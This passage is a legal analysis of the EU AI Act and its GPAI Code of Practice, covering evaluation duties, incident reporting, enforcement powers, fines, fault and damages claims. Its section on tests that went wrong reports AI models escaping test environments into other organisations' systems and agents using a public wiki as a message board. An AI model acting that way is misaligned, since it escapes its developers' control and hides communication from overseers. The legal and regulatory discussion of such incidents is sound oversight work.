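The developer must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that qualifies as a reference, or the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone suitable. In the second case, the developer must treat the lack of an outside evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing what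 they find.

This is an obligation of means, so a developer that searches properly but finds no one suitable has kept its commitment. The search is likely to be questioned, however, if the developer advertised for only a few weeks during the summer holidays and rejected every applicant.

### When something goes wrong

Developers must look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports and social media, rather than only wait for users to report them. The deadlines for the first report are mostly the same as for high-risk systems, but they run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Code adds a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or the model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

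The developer follows up at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

A recital adds that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This implies that an incident can happen without the developer having done wrong, and it gives companies less reason to hide one. The analysis of the cause could still show that the developer ignored a warning.

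### The legal effect of signing

Signing the Code is voluntary and gives developers less protection than a harmonised standard would. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. But according to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". By the chapter's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

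A developer that kept every commitment in the code could therefore still be in breach of Article 55, and the AI Office would not have to rebut a presumption first. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and has already confirmed that this one is.

Signing the Code of Practice has larger practical benefits than legal ones. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

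Developers that don't sign the Code of Practice must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. They have the same legal duties as signatories but must design their own way of meeting them. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* predicts that the Code will become a benchmark for these developers too. That seems right, since officials who regularly read signatories' reports will naturally compare other companies with the signatories.

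A company that refused to sign the Code of Practice can still argue, as signatories no longer can, that Article 55 itself does not prohibit releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable. The Commission would answer that a company has not adequately mitigated a risk if it remains unacceptable. No court has considered the point.

### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, which had declined to sign, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

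### How developers compare

No study appears to have scored developers' documents against the final Code. Outsiders could not do this thoroughly, because the model reports go to the AI Office and developers have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched companies' public commitments and practices to the Code's third draft. It shows which measures had precedents in the industry but does not test compliance.

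In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

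These criteria differ from the Code's, and some are stricter. For example, under these criteria a company should state the maximum risk it will accept as a probability and severity of harm, while under the Code it can use tiers based on capabilities. A low score therefore does not by itself show that a company has breached the Code. The scores also reflect what companies had promised in public, and companies may do more than that or tell the AI Office more.

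Some of the gaps are in things the Code requires. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, but all twelve developers scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. The Code also treats its rules on responsibility as met if, among other things, a senior manager who does not run research or products monitors the risks, but the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was zero.

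In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested the models themselves on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted under the Code's four named risks. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting, with documents and pressure to finish a task. The table shows the average scores, where higher means safer, beside each developer's position on the Code.

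| Developer | Signed the Code? | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 67.5 |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | Not listed | 59.3 |
| Google | Yes | 50.9 |
| Alibaba | Not listed | 48.3 |
| Meta | No | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | 31.6 |
| Mistral | Yes | 17.9 |

The highest and lowest scores both belong to companies that signed the whole Code, so a signature is a poor guide to how a model behaves. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst response to each item, so the averages obscure large differences between responses. Where a benchmark had no fixed answer, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-scoring companies, did the grading. This raises the possibility of bias, although their grades agreed with those of human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

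The index measures behaviour, and risk depends on capability as well. Its users can allow for this with the formula

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's capability and w is the weight on capability. Take w = 0.5. A well-behaved but powerful model with s = 75 and c = 70 gets √(75 × 30) ≈ 47, and a badly behaved but weak one with s = 30 and c = 20 gets √(30 × 80) ≈ 49. The two come out almost equal. A low score like Mistral's therefore does not show that the company broke its commitments, which depend on how dangerous its models could actually be.

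### When the whole industry lags

Article 55(1)(b), as interpreted in the Code, is probably the closest thing in the Act to a duty of care. The developer must investigate, set a limit it can justify and act on what it learns, but it is not automatically at fault if harm follows. The duty-of-care reading is right about this part of the Act, with two exceptions. It does not fit most of Article 53, and the Code's state-of-the-art standard requires more than a reasonable competitor would do.

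If reasonable care means what the industry does, a developer could meet that standard by matching its rivals while still doing very little. A median of 18 per cent suggests that the usual level is low, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and how often they require tests.

The Code's drafters partly dealt with this by defining the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Ignoring a testing method that only academics use can therefore count against a developer. The tugboat owners who had no radios because nobody else had them would struggle to defend themselves under this definition.

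In other places the Code does let a developer's duties depend on what others have done. It does not require a developer to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little. But it means that a company can release developers of less capable models from that commitment by publishing a powerful model, even if the company never signed the Code. A model that came out before the Code can also serve as the safe reference for a new one, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

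Several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Measure 4.1 does not mention competitors, so a developer could try to justify accepting more risk by pointing to a rival that already has. The AI Office would then have to decide whether this explains why the risk is acceptable or only why the developer wants to accept it.

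The AI Office seems unlikely to excuse a failing because it is common. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the Office was expected to begin with safety and security problems that are widespread among all developers. The Office can also use the gap between 18 and 54 per cent as an argument, because companies can't easily call something impossible if another company already does it.

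This argument stops applying where nobody has a good method for finding or controlling a risk. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were mostly still research plans, and that most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not thought of. A developer could therefore use the best available methods and still offer little protection. Much then depends on whether the AI Office will reject a developer's own finding that the risk is acceptable.

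## How public authorities can enforce the standard

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to overrule a developer's judgment that its model's risk is acceptable. It can test the model, ask for stronger safeguards and, in an extreme case, ask the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can also fine the developer, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A careful developer may therefore have to change its model without being fined. The hiring company will probably be in a similar position from December 2027, although the law on its fines is less clear.

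### Which authority is responsible

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that run on a model from the same company or corporate group. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

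| Product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| Hiring software that runs on another company's model | National authority |
| Hiring software from the model's own developer, or from its subsidiary | AI Office |
| A tool for ranking applicants inside a very large platform such as LinkedIn | AI Office |
| A model developer's own system for a power grid, a medical device or a court | National authority |

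Two authorities can supervise the same case. If a model developer sells hiring software to a supermarket chain, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the chain. If the national authority suspects the developer of a breach, it must send the AI Office its evidence and ask it to act. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

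### What an authority can demand

If the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its new model would be of little use to hackers, it can use three articles of the Act.

Under Article 91, which SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces, the Commission can ask for the documents that the developer has to keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92 it can test the model, or have outside experts do so, and require the developer to provide access. Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to change something. RGPD's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the options:

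- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documents, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if testing under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first option doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. So to demand better safeguards against hacking, the Commission seems to need its own test results, not just weaknesses in the developer's report. But none of the options requires the Commission to show that the developer was careless. Even a recall only has to meet the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

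The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one. The AI Office may talk to the developer first. In these talks, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding (Cornelißen, 2026). In the same article, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told reporters on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

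The AI Office has more intrusive powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. They can also order the company to keep documents that they may need later. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for such inspections of companies that only supply a model.

National authorities can use the general powers in the EU's market surveillance regulation, including the power to buy products under a cover identity. An official could therefore pose as an employer, buy the hiring software and feed it matched applications from people over and under fifty. If the documents and tests are not enough, the authority can demand the source code.

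When the AI Office finds that a company it supervises does not comply, it must adopt a decision that says so and, where relevant, order the company to comply within a reasonable time. A fine "may" accompany the decision. These rules do not make the finding or the order depend on fault, and neither does the national procedure in Article 79. A company can avoid a finding by offering commitments that the AI Office accepts and makes binding. The case then stays closed unless the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the information it provided turns out to be wrong.

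### How large the fines can be

The table's figures for Article 99 come from Sorena, a compliance vendor, and those for Article 101 come from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI system (Article 99) | 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking the listed duties of providers, deployers and others (Article 99) | 15 million euros or 3 per cent |
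| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (Article 99) | 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent |
| Breaches by developers of general-purpose models, including failure to answer a request or give access (Article 101) | 15 million euros or 3 per cent |

The higher of the two amounts normally applies. Under Article 99, the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies, but Article 101 has no such reduction. If the hiring company has a turnover of 20 million euros, it could pay at most 3 per cent of that, or 600,000 euros, for breaching Article 15. A multinational with a turnover of 2 billion euros could pay up to 60 million.

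A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue equals about eleven days' revenue (0.03 × 365). If the hiring software is the company's only product and all its customers are in the EU, an order that kept the software off the market for two weeks would cost it more in lost sales than the largest possible fine. Such a company has more reason to fear the order than the fine, and the authority can issue the order however careful the company was.

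The size of a fine can also depend on who supervises the company. Article 99 lists the duties that carry the 3 per cent maximum. The list includes everything in Article 16, and therefore the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It leaves out the duties to monitor a system after sale and report serious incidents, for which each member state sets its own penalties. The amendment lets the AI Office apply the 3 per cent maximum to any provision that a company under its supervision has infringed. The office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a company ignores certain orders.

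### Where intent or negligence matters

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer of a general-purpose model only when it finds that the developer infringed the rules "intentionally or negligently". When it sets the amount, it must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and take account of commitments the developer made under a code of practice.

Article 99, which covers the hiring company, does not say that a fine requires fault. It gives authorities a list of circumstances to consider when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large to make it. These include:

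- whether the infringement was intentional or negligent;
- the company's responsibility, in view of the technical and organisational measures it took;
- whether it reported the infringement itself and cooperated afterwards;
- what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected.

As written, Article 99 treats care as a reason for leniency, so an authority could still fine a careful company. But the EU's top court has interpreted a very similar list of factors in the GDPR as allowing fines only where there was fault.

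In that case, *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), Berlin's data protection authority fined a German property company about 14 million euros for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether the authority had to prove intent or negligence, or whether the breach alone was enough. On 5 December 2023 the Court answered that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement. It pointed out that the GDPR includes intent and negligence in its list of relevant circumstances, and that nothing in the list suggests liability without fault.

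The same argument applies to Article 99 of the AI Act, whose list also includes intent and negligence but not the absence of fault. But the Court might not reach the same result. In *Deutsche Wohnen* it relied partly on another paragraph of the GDPR, about companies that "intentionally or negligently" infringe several provisions at once, and Article 99 has no equivalent. The AI Act's legislators also wrote a fault requirement into Article 101 but not Article 99, perhaps deliberately. Article 99 leaves more of the rules on penalties to the member states, and the Court does not object in principle to penalties without fault. In *Urbán* (2012) it accepted a Hungarian system that penalised road hauliers for errors in drivers' records without proof of fault, although it found the flat-rate fine disproportionate.

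The Court would probably still require fault because the two lists are so alike and the fines are so large. If it did not, a careful company could at least expect a smaller fine.

Negligence here differs somewhat from negligence in a claim for damages. In *Deutsche Wohnen* the Court asked whether the company could have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, and held that it did not matter whether the company knew which rule it was breaking. The authority need not show that senior managers knew about the conduct. The test comes from competition law, where the Court held in *Schenker* (2013) that a company could not escape a fine by relying on mistaken advice from its lawyers.

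The table applies this to the hiring company after December 2027, assuming that fines do require fault.

| What happened | Order to change the software | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier mislabelled test data, careful checks missed it, and accuracy is 88 per cent instead of the declared 95 | Yes | Probably not |
| An engineer saw that accuracy was too low and released the software without telling the managers | Yes | Yes |
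| A lawyer wrongly advised that the software was not high-risk, so the company skipped the requirements | Yes | Probably, perhaps a reduced one |
| The software meets every requirement but still presents a risk | Yes, under Article 82 | No |

In the first row, the conformity reading determines whether the company has broken Article 15, but whether it is fined depends on something close to the duty-of-care reading. So a company that loses the argument about what Article 15 requires can still use its test reports when the authority considers a fine.

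A negligence requirement makes less difference for a duty such as Article 55(1)(b), which requires a developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can hardly find that a developer did too little about a risk without also finding that it was careless. The requirement therefore protects companies mainly where the underlying duty is strict.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, and the Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September. Cornelißen reports that more than thirty providers received one. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article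 55. Mätzler represents model developers before the AI Office and had found its approach very cooperative until then.

When the AI Office supervises an AI system, the amended Act lets a company decline a simple request for information, but not a decision requiring it to reply. Article 101 doesn't make this distinction for models. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer for refusing an information request even if it has done nothing else wrong.

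Regnier said that one group of questions covered safety and security, especially for the most advanced models, and the other covered copyright and transparency. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some. The August requests went mainly to companies outside that dialogue, so they don't show which developers the AI Office worried about most.

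The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after the incidents described below. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These are largely questions about precautions. The first report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), appeared on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises it, adds that the office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

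No fine or order has followed so far. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic formally, possibly starting that month or in January. Its spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers tests that go wrong

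In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed something similar in September. The Commission and several lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He doubts that a company has put a model into service if the model escaped from a test.

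A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the AI Office would not police testing as such, but said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. One of OpenAI's incidents involved Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that operates worldwide and has customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why someone should have the power to act, but the exemption depends on the stage of development and does not mention effects on the market. The text of the Act gives the Commission better arguments.

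Its best argument rests on Article 55(1)(b), which covers systemic risks arising from a model's development as well as from its release or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would fit this argument. A developer's lawyer could reply that the duty begins only when the company releases the model, and that the company must then look back at risks from development. On that view, the exemption would protect a company most if it never released the model.

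The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data. A test that was supposed to stay inside a simulation fits that definition poorly, even though the models entered real computers, so this limit on the exemption gives the Commission only weak support.

Timing may matter more than either argument, because the exemption for work before release does not obviously cover tests of a model that the developer was already selling in the EU.

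If the Act applies, an escape alone would probably not prove a breach, just as the hack alone did not in the Bulgarian tax agency case. The AI Office would have to ask whether the developer had considered that the model might escape, how well it had isolated the test, and how quickly it noticed and reported the problem. A developer whose model escaped during a test after the July disclosures would find it harder to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

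The duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" may be easier to enforce, because an authority can identify a late report from the dates without deciding how well a reasonable developer would have isolated its test. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about that incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

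### Few officials and hard questions

When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the unit responsible for using them had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one official for each company that received a request in August. The developers they supervise include some of the richest companies in the world.

The unit has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency has also been testing advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the budget, but does not set a number of staff. It also lets the Office charge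 a non-compliant company that it supervises for the full cost of the case.

National authorities were further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing that only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. Some of the others may have chosen their authorities without notifying the Commission, and more have probably notified it since. The delay of the high-risk requirements to December 2027 gives the remaining states more time, but an authority that opens in November 2027 will have little experience of testing hiring software.

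Authorities also depend on others to report problems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. According to Euronews, the Scientific Panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported. The AI Office now has a tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a rejected applicant can complain to a national authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance, but Article 85 does not oblige it to open a case.

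An authority that investigates may find it hard to prove that a company's precautions were unreasonable. It has to establish what the company knew at the time, what else the company could have done, and whether a competent company would have done it. The company knows far more about this than the authority does, and it can usually find an expert who will defend its choices. Hindsight makes the task look easier than it is, because a risk that seems obvious after an incident may have been one of several hundred on the company's list.

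The August requests may help. If thirty developers describe how they isolate their tests, the AI Office will know much more about normal practice than any outsider does, and can ask a developer that does less to explain why. But it will learn only what developers choose to tell it, unless it checks their answers with evaluations under Article 92. It also can't tell from a survey whether the whole industry does too little.

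An authority with few staff has good reason to begin with missing summaries of training data, late incident reports and misleading answers to requests for information, because these are much easier to prove than poor judgement about risk.

### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The EU already enforces duties of this kind under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms, which calls them "due diligence obligations". The largest platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, which the AI Act does not require of model developers. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, again only if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

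The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. It suspected, among other things, that X was doing too little about illegal content and manipulation. Two years later, on 5 December 2025, it fined X 120 million euros for three other infringements:

- X sold its blue checkmark to anyone who paid, which misled users about which accounts it had verified;
- its public archive of advertisements lacked required information and was hard to use;
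- it obstructed researchers who were entitled to study its public data.

The fine was the first under the DSA, so the Commission had not previously punished any platform for poor risk mitigation. The part of the X case that dealt with illegal content and manipulation remained open. In June and July 2025, the Commission had told the online marketplaces AliExpress and Temu that it thought they had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of illegal products. These findings were preliminary, and a company can contest such findings before any decision.

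Another case about risk ended without a fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for failing to assess whether a rewards programme might be addictive before launching it in France and Spain. The programme paid users for watching videos. TikTok withdrew it and promised not to bring it back to the EU. The Commission made that promise binding and closed the case in August 2024, about three and a half months after opening it. Accepting the promise ended the programme much sooner than trying to prove that TikTok's precautions were unreasonable would have, but it left no ruling on what precautions would have been reasonable.

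The AI Act allows the same kind of settlement. Developers may well prefer to offer commitments, and a small AI Office may be glad to accept them. That could make models safer quite quickly, but it could also leave companies and courts with few decisions on how much care the Act requires.

The AI Act and the DSA overlap where a platform contains an AI system. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the assessment of such a system starts with the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and audit under the DSA. For a tool that ranks applicants inside LinkedIn, the AI Office would therefore start with documents produced under a due diligence law, but it could still find that the tool breaches the AI Act.

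## What injured people can claim

Fines under the Act go to public budgets, and an order to correct a system comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed. The Act gives nobody a right to damages, according to Wolters Kluwer's two-part legal blog post *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*. The AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, so injured people have to rely on other laws. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei about the gaps this leaves and the case for new European rules.

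Suppose a hospital buys the triage software in March 2028, when the Act's requirements for such systems apply. A woman arrives with nausea and a pain in her jaw, which are unusual signs of a heart attack. The software puts her near the bottom of the queue, and the nurse accepts the ranking. She waits four hours, and her heart is permanently damaged. Whether the maker's precautions protect it from her claim depends on which law she brings it under.

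### A complaint and an explanation

The patient can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority need not open a case. Unlike data protection law, the AI Act has no rule letting people go to court if the authority leaves them without news of their complaint for three months. Wolters Kluwer's post argues that the right to complain changes little, because the outcome still depends on officials with limited capacity. At most, a complaint may lead an authority to make the software safer for other people.

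She can also ask the hospital for an explanation under Article 86. This right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover AI in an Annex I product, such as an insulin pump, unless Annex III also lists its use.

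The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide that right, so *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), written for an Austrian ministry, examines it together with the GDPR. The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's version in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the check had used their data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. The GDPR right is limited to automated decisions without real human involvement, whereas Article 86 also applies when a person, such as a nurse, makes the final decision.

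In *Private Enforcement im Digitalen Binnenmarkt*, Bauermeister and Schwamberger (2025) count the right to an explanation among the rights people can enforce in the ordinary courts. The patient might learn from an honest explanation that the software gave little weight to jaw pain, which would help her decide whom to sue. But the hospital may not know how often the software makes this mistake or whether its maker knew about it, and Article 86 gives her no right to compensation.

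### Negligence

The Act does not define what care the maker owed the patient, but a court hearing an ordinary negligence claim can use it as evidence. Bauermeister and Schwamberger mention this as one way EU digital law can support private claims, since national courts can draw on an EU rule when defining a national duty of care.

Suppose the maker tested the software almost entirely on men, although women more often have unusual symptoms. Article 10 requires data that sufficiently represents the people the system will be used on. A judge could conclude that a competent maker would have known this in 2028 and checked. The maker could still argue that it guarded against the same danger another way, because in most negligence claims the Act's requirements are only evidence of what was reasonable.

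French courts are stricter and generally treat the breach of a statutory duty as fault in itself. A claim there against a careful maker could therefore depend on which reading of Article 15 is right.

The Act is less useful against older software. A system already on sale before December 2027 may never have to meet Article 10, in which case its maker would have broken no rule. The patient could still cite the Article to show that the industry had known about unrepresentative data for years.

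Complying with the Act would help the maker but would not settle the case, because courts usually treat safety rules as a minimum. In 2009 the German Federal Court of Justice considered a claim by a driver who blamed his stroke on side airbags that had gone off on an uneven roadside. The court held that a car maker must take the reasonable precautions that the latest science and technology make possible, and that the industry's usual practice may fall short of this. It allowed cost to be considered in judging what was reasonable. A triage company that followed every relevant standard could therefore still lose if it knew of a danger that the standards did not address.

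German courts also help people injured by products to prove their case. In a 1968 case about contaminated vaccine that had killed thousands of chickens, the same court held that once a claimant shows that a defective product caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. So if the patient proved that defective software caused the injury, the maker would have to prove that it had taken care. It could win the case with its test reports, much as good security records could have helped the Bulgarian tax agency.

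### Breach of a protective statute

Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes a person liable for breaching a law that is meant to protect someone else. The patient would have to establish that:

1. the provision protects individuals, and not only the public in general;
2. it protects people like her against this kind of harm;
3. the maker breached it;
4. the breach caused her injury;
5. the maker was at fault.

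According to Wolters Kluwer's post, German case law also requires a damages claim to fit into the overall system of liability. If the claim is based on a provision of the AI Act, courts must also consider what EU law requires.

The fault condition largely removes the difference between the two readings. Section 823(2) expressly provides that if a protective law can be breached without fault, a person who breaches it owes damages only if they were at fault. So even if Article 15 requires a result and the software doesn't achieve it, a maker that took reasonable care does not have to pay. German courts often infer fault from a breach, but mainly where the law specifies what to do, as with the duty to build in logging. The inference would be weaker for "an appropriate level of accuracy", which sets a goal but leaves the method open.

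Claiming under a protective statute is most useful to people who have lost only money. Ordinary German negligence law protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but usually not income as such. A protective statute can cover lost income if the statute is meant to protect it. A woman whom hiring software ranked too low after a career break might claim her lost salary from the software's maker, if Article 10 counts as a protective statute.

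Which provisions qualify is disputed. Wolters Kluwer's post argues that two of the duties on developers of general-purpose models do, the copyright policy and the summary of training content. Its reasons are that copyright belongs to individuals, that the summary should, according to the preamble, help copyright holders enforce their rights, and that authorities cannot realistically pursue every breach. The post does not cover the requirements for high-risk systems.

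The Court of Justice has not been consistent about when EU law requires member states to allow such claims. Sierek's *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?* compares the main cases.

- In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court allowed a fruit company to sue a competitor for breaking EU labelling rules, because the authorities would struggle to detect every breach.
- In *Genil 48* (2013), on financial services, and in the breast implant case against TÜV Rheinland, it left national law to decide on damages, although the EU rules protected investors and patients.
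- In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), it required member states to give buyers a claim against makers of cars with illegal emissions devices. The certificate of conformity that came with each car created a direct link between maker and buyer.

Sierek, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for private law in Hamburg, concludes that states must provide a damages claim where EU law would otherwise be ineffective, either because authorities miss too many breaches or because the law creates duties between private parties. Sierek thinks the EU's digital regulations, including the AI Act, regularly require such claims, but warns that companies unsure how much care the law requires may abandon lawful products for fear of lawsuits. This is a real danger under the AI Act because it relies so heavily on the word "appropriate".

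The patient can argue that one of the Act's stated aims is to protect health, and that authorities with few staff will not test every triage system. The maker can reply that it sold the software to the hospital, so it has no direct link to her of the kind in *Mercedes-Benz*. She probably has the better argument on the requirements for data, oversight and accuracy, since German lawyers generally accept that the basic duty to sell only safe products is a protective law. Her argument is much weaker for registration and technical documentation, which mainly help the authorities, and it is also doubtful for Article 55, which concerns large-scale harm to society.

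A claimant who won that argument would still face the question of fault. After the *Mercedes-Benz* ruling, the German Federal Court of Justice awarded car buyers between 5 and 15 per cent of the purchase price, but only if the manufacturer had been at least negligent.

### The Product Liability Directive

Under the new Product Liability Directive, the patient does not have to prove fault, and the maker cannot avoid liability by proving that it was careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording said "after 9 December", while the old law covers only products sold before that date, so neither law would have covered products first sold that day. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a one-line correction, fixed this in May.

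Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and that the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app in Austria, thinks the directive will matter more than the AI Act to small software firms.

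A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient might also be able to claim damages from the state for the delay.

**Who is liable.** The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states that providers of AI systems under the AI Act count as manufacturers. If a defect in another company's language model made the triage software defective, the patient could probably sue that company too, as the maker of a component. If the software's maker is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative.

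**Which harms count.** Only natural persons can claim, and only for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
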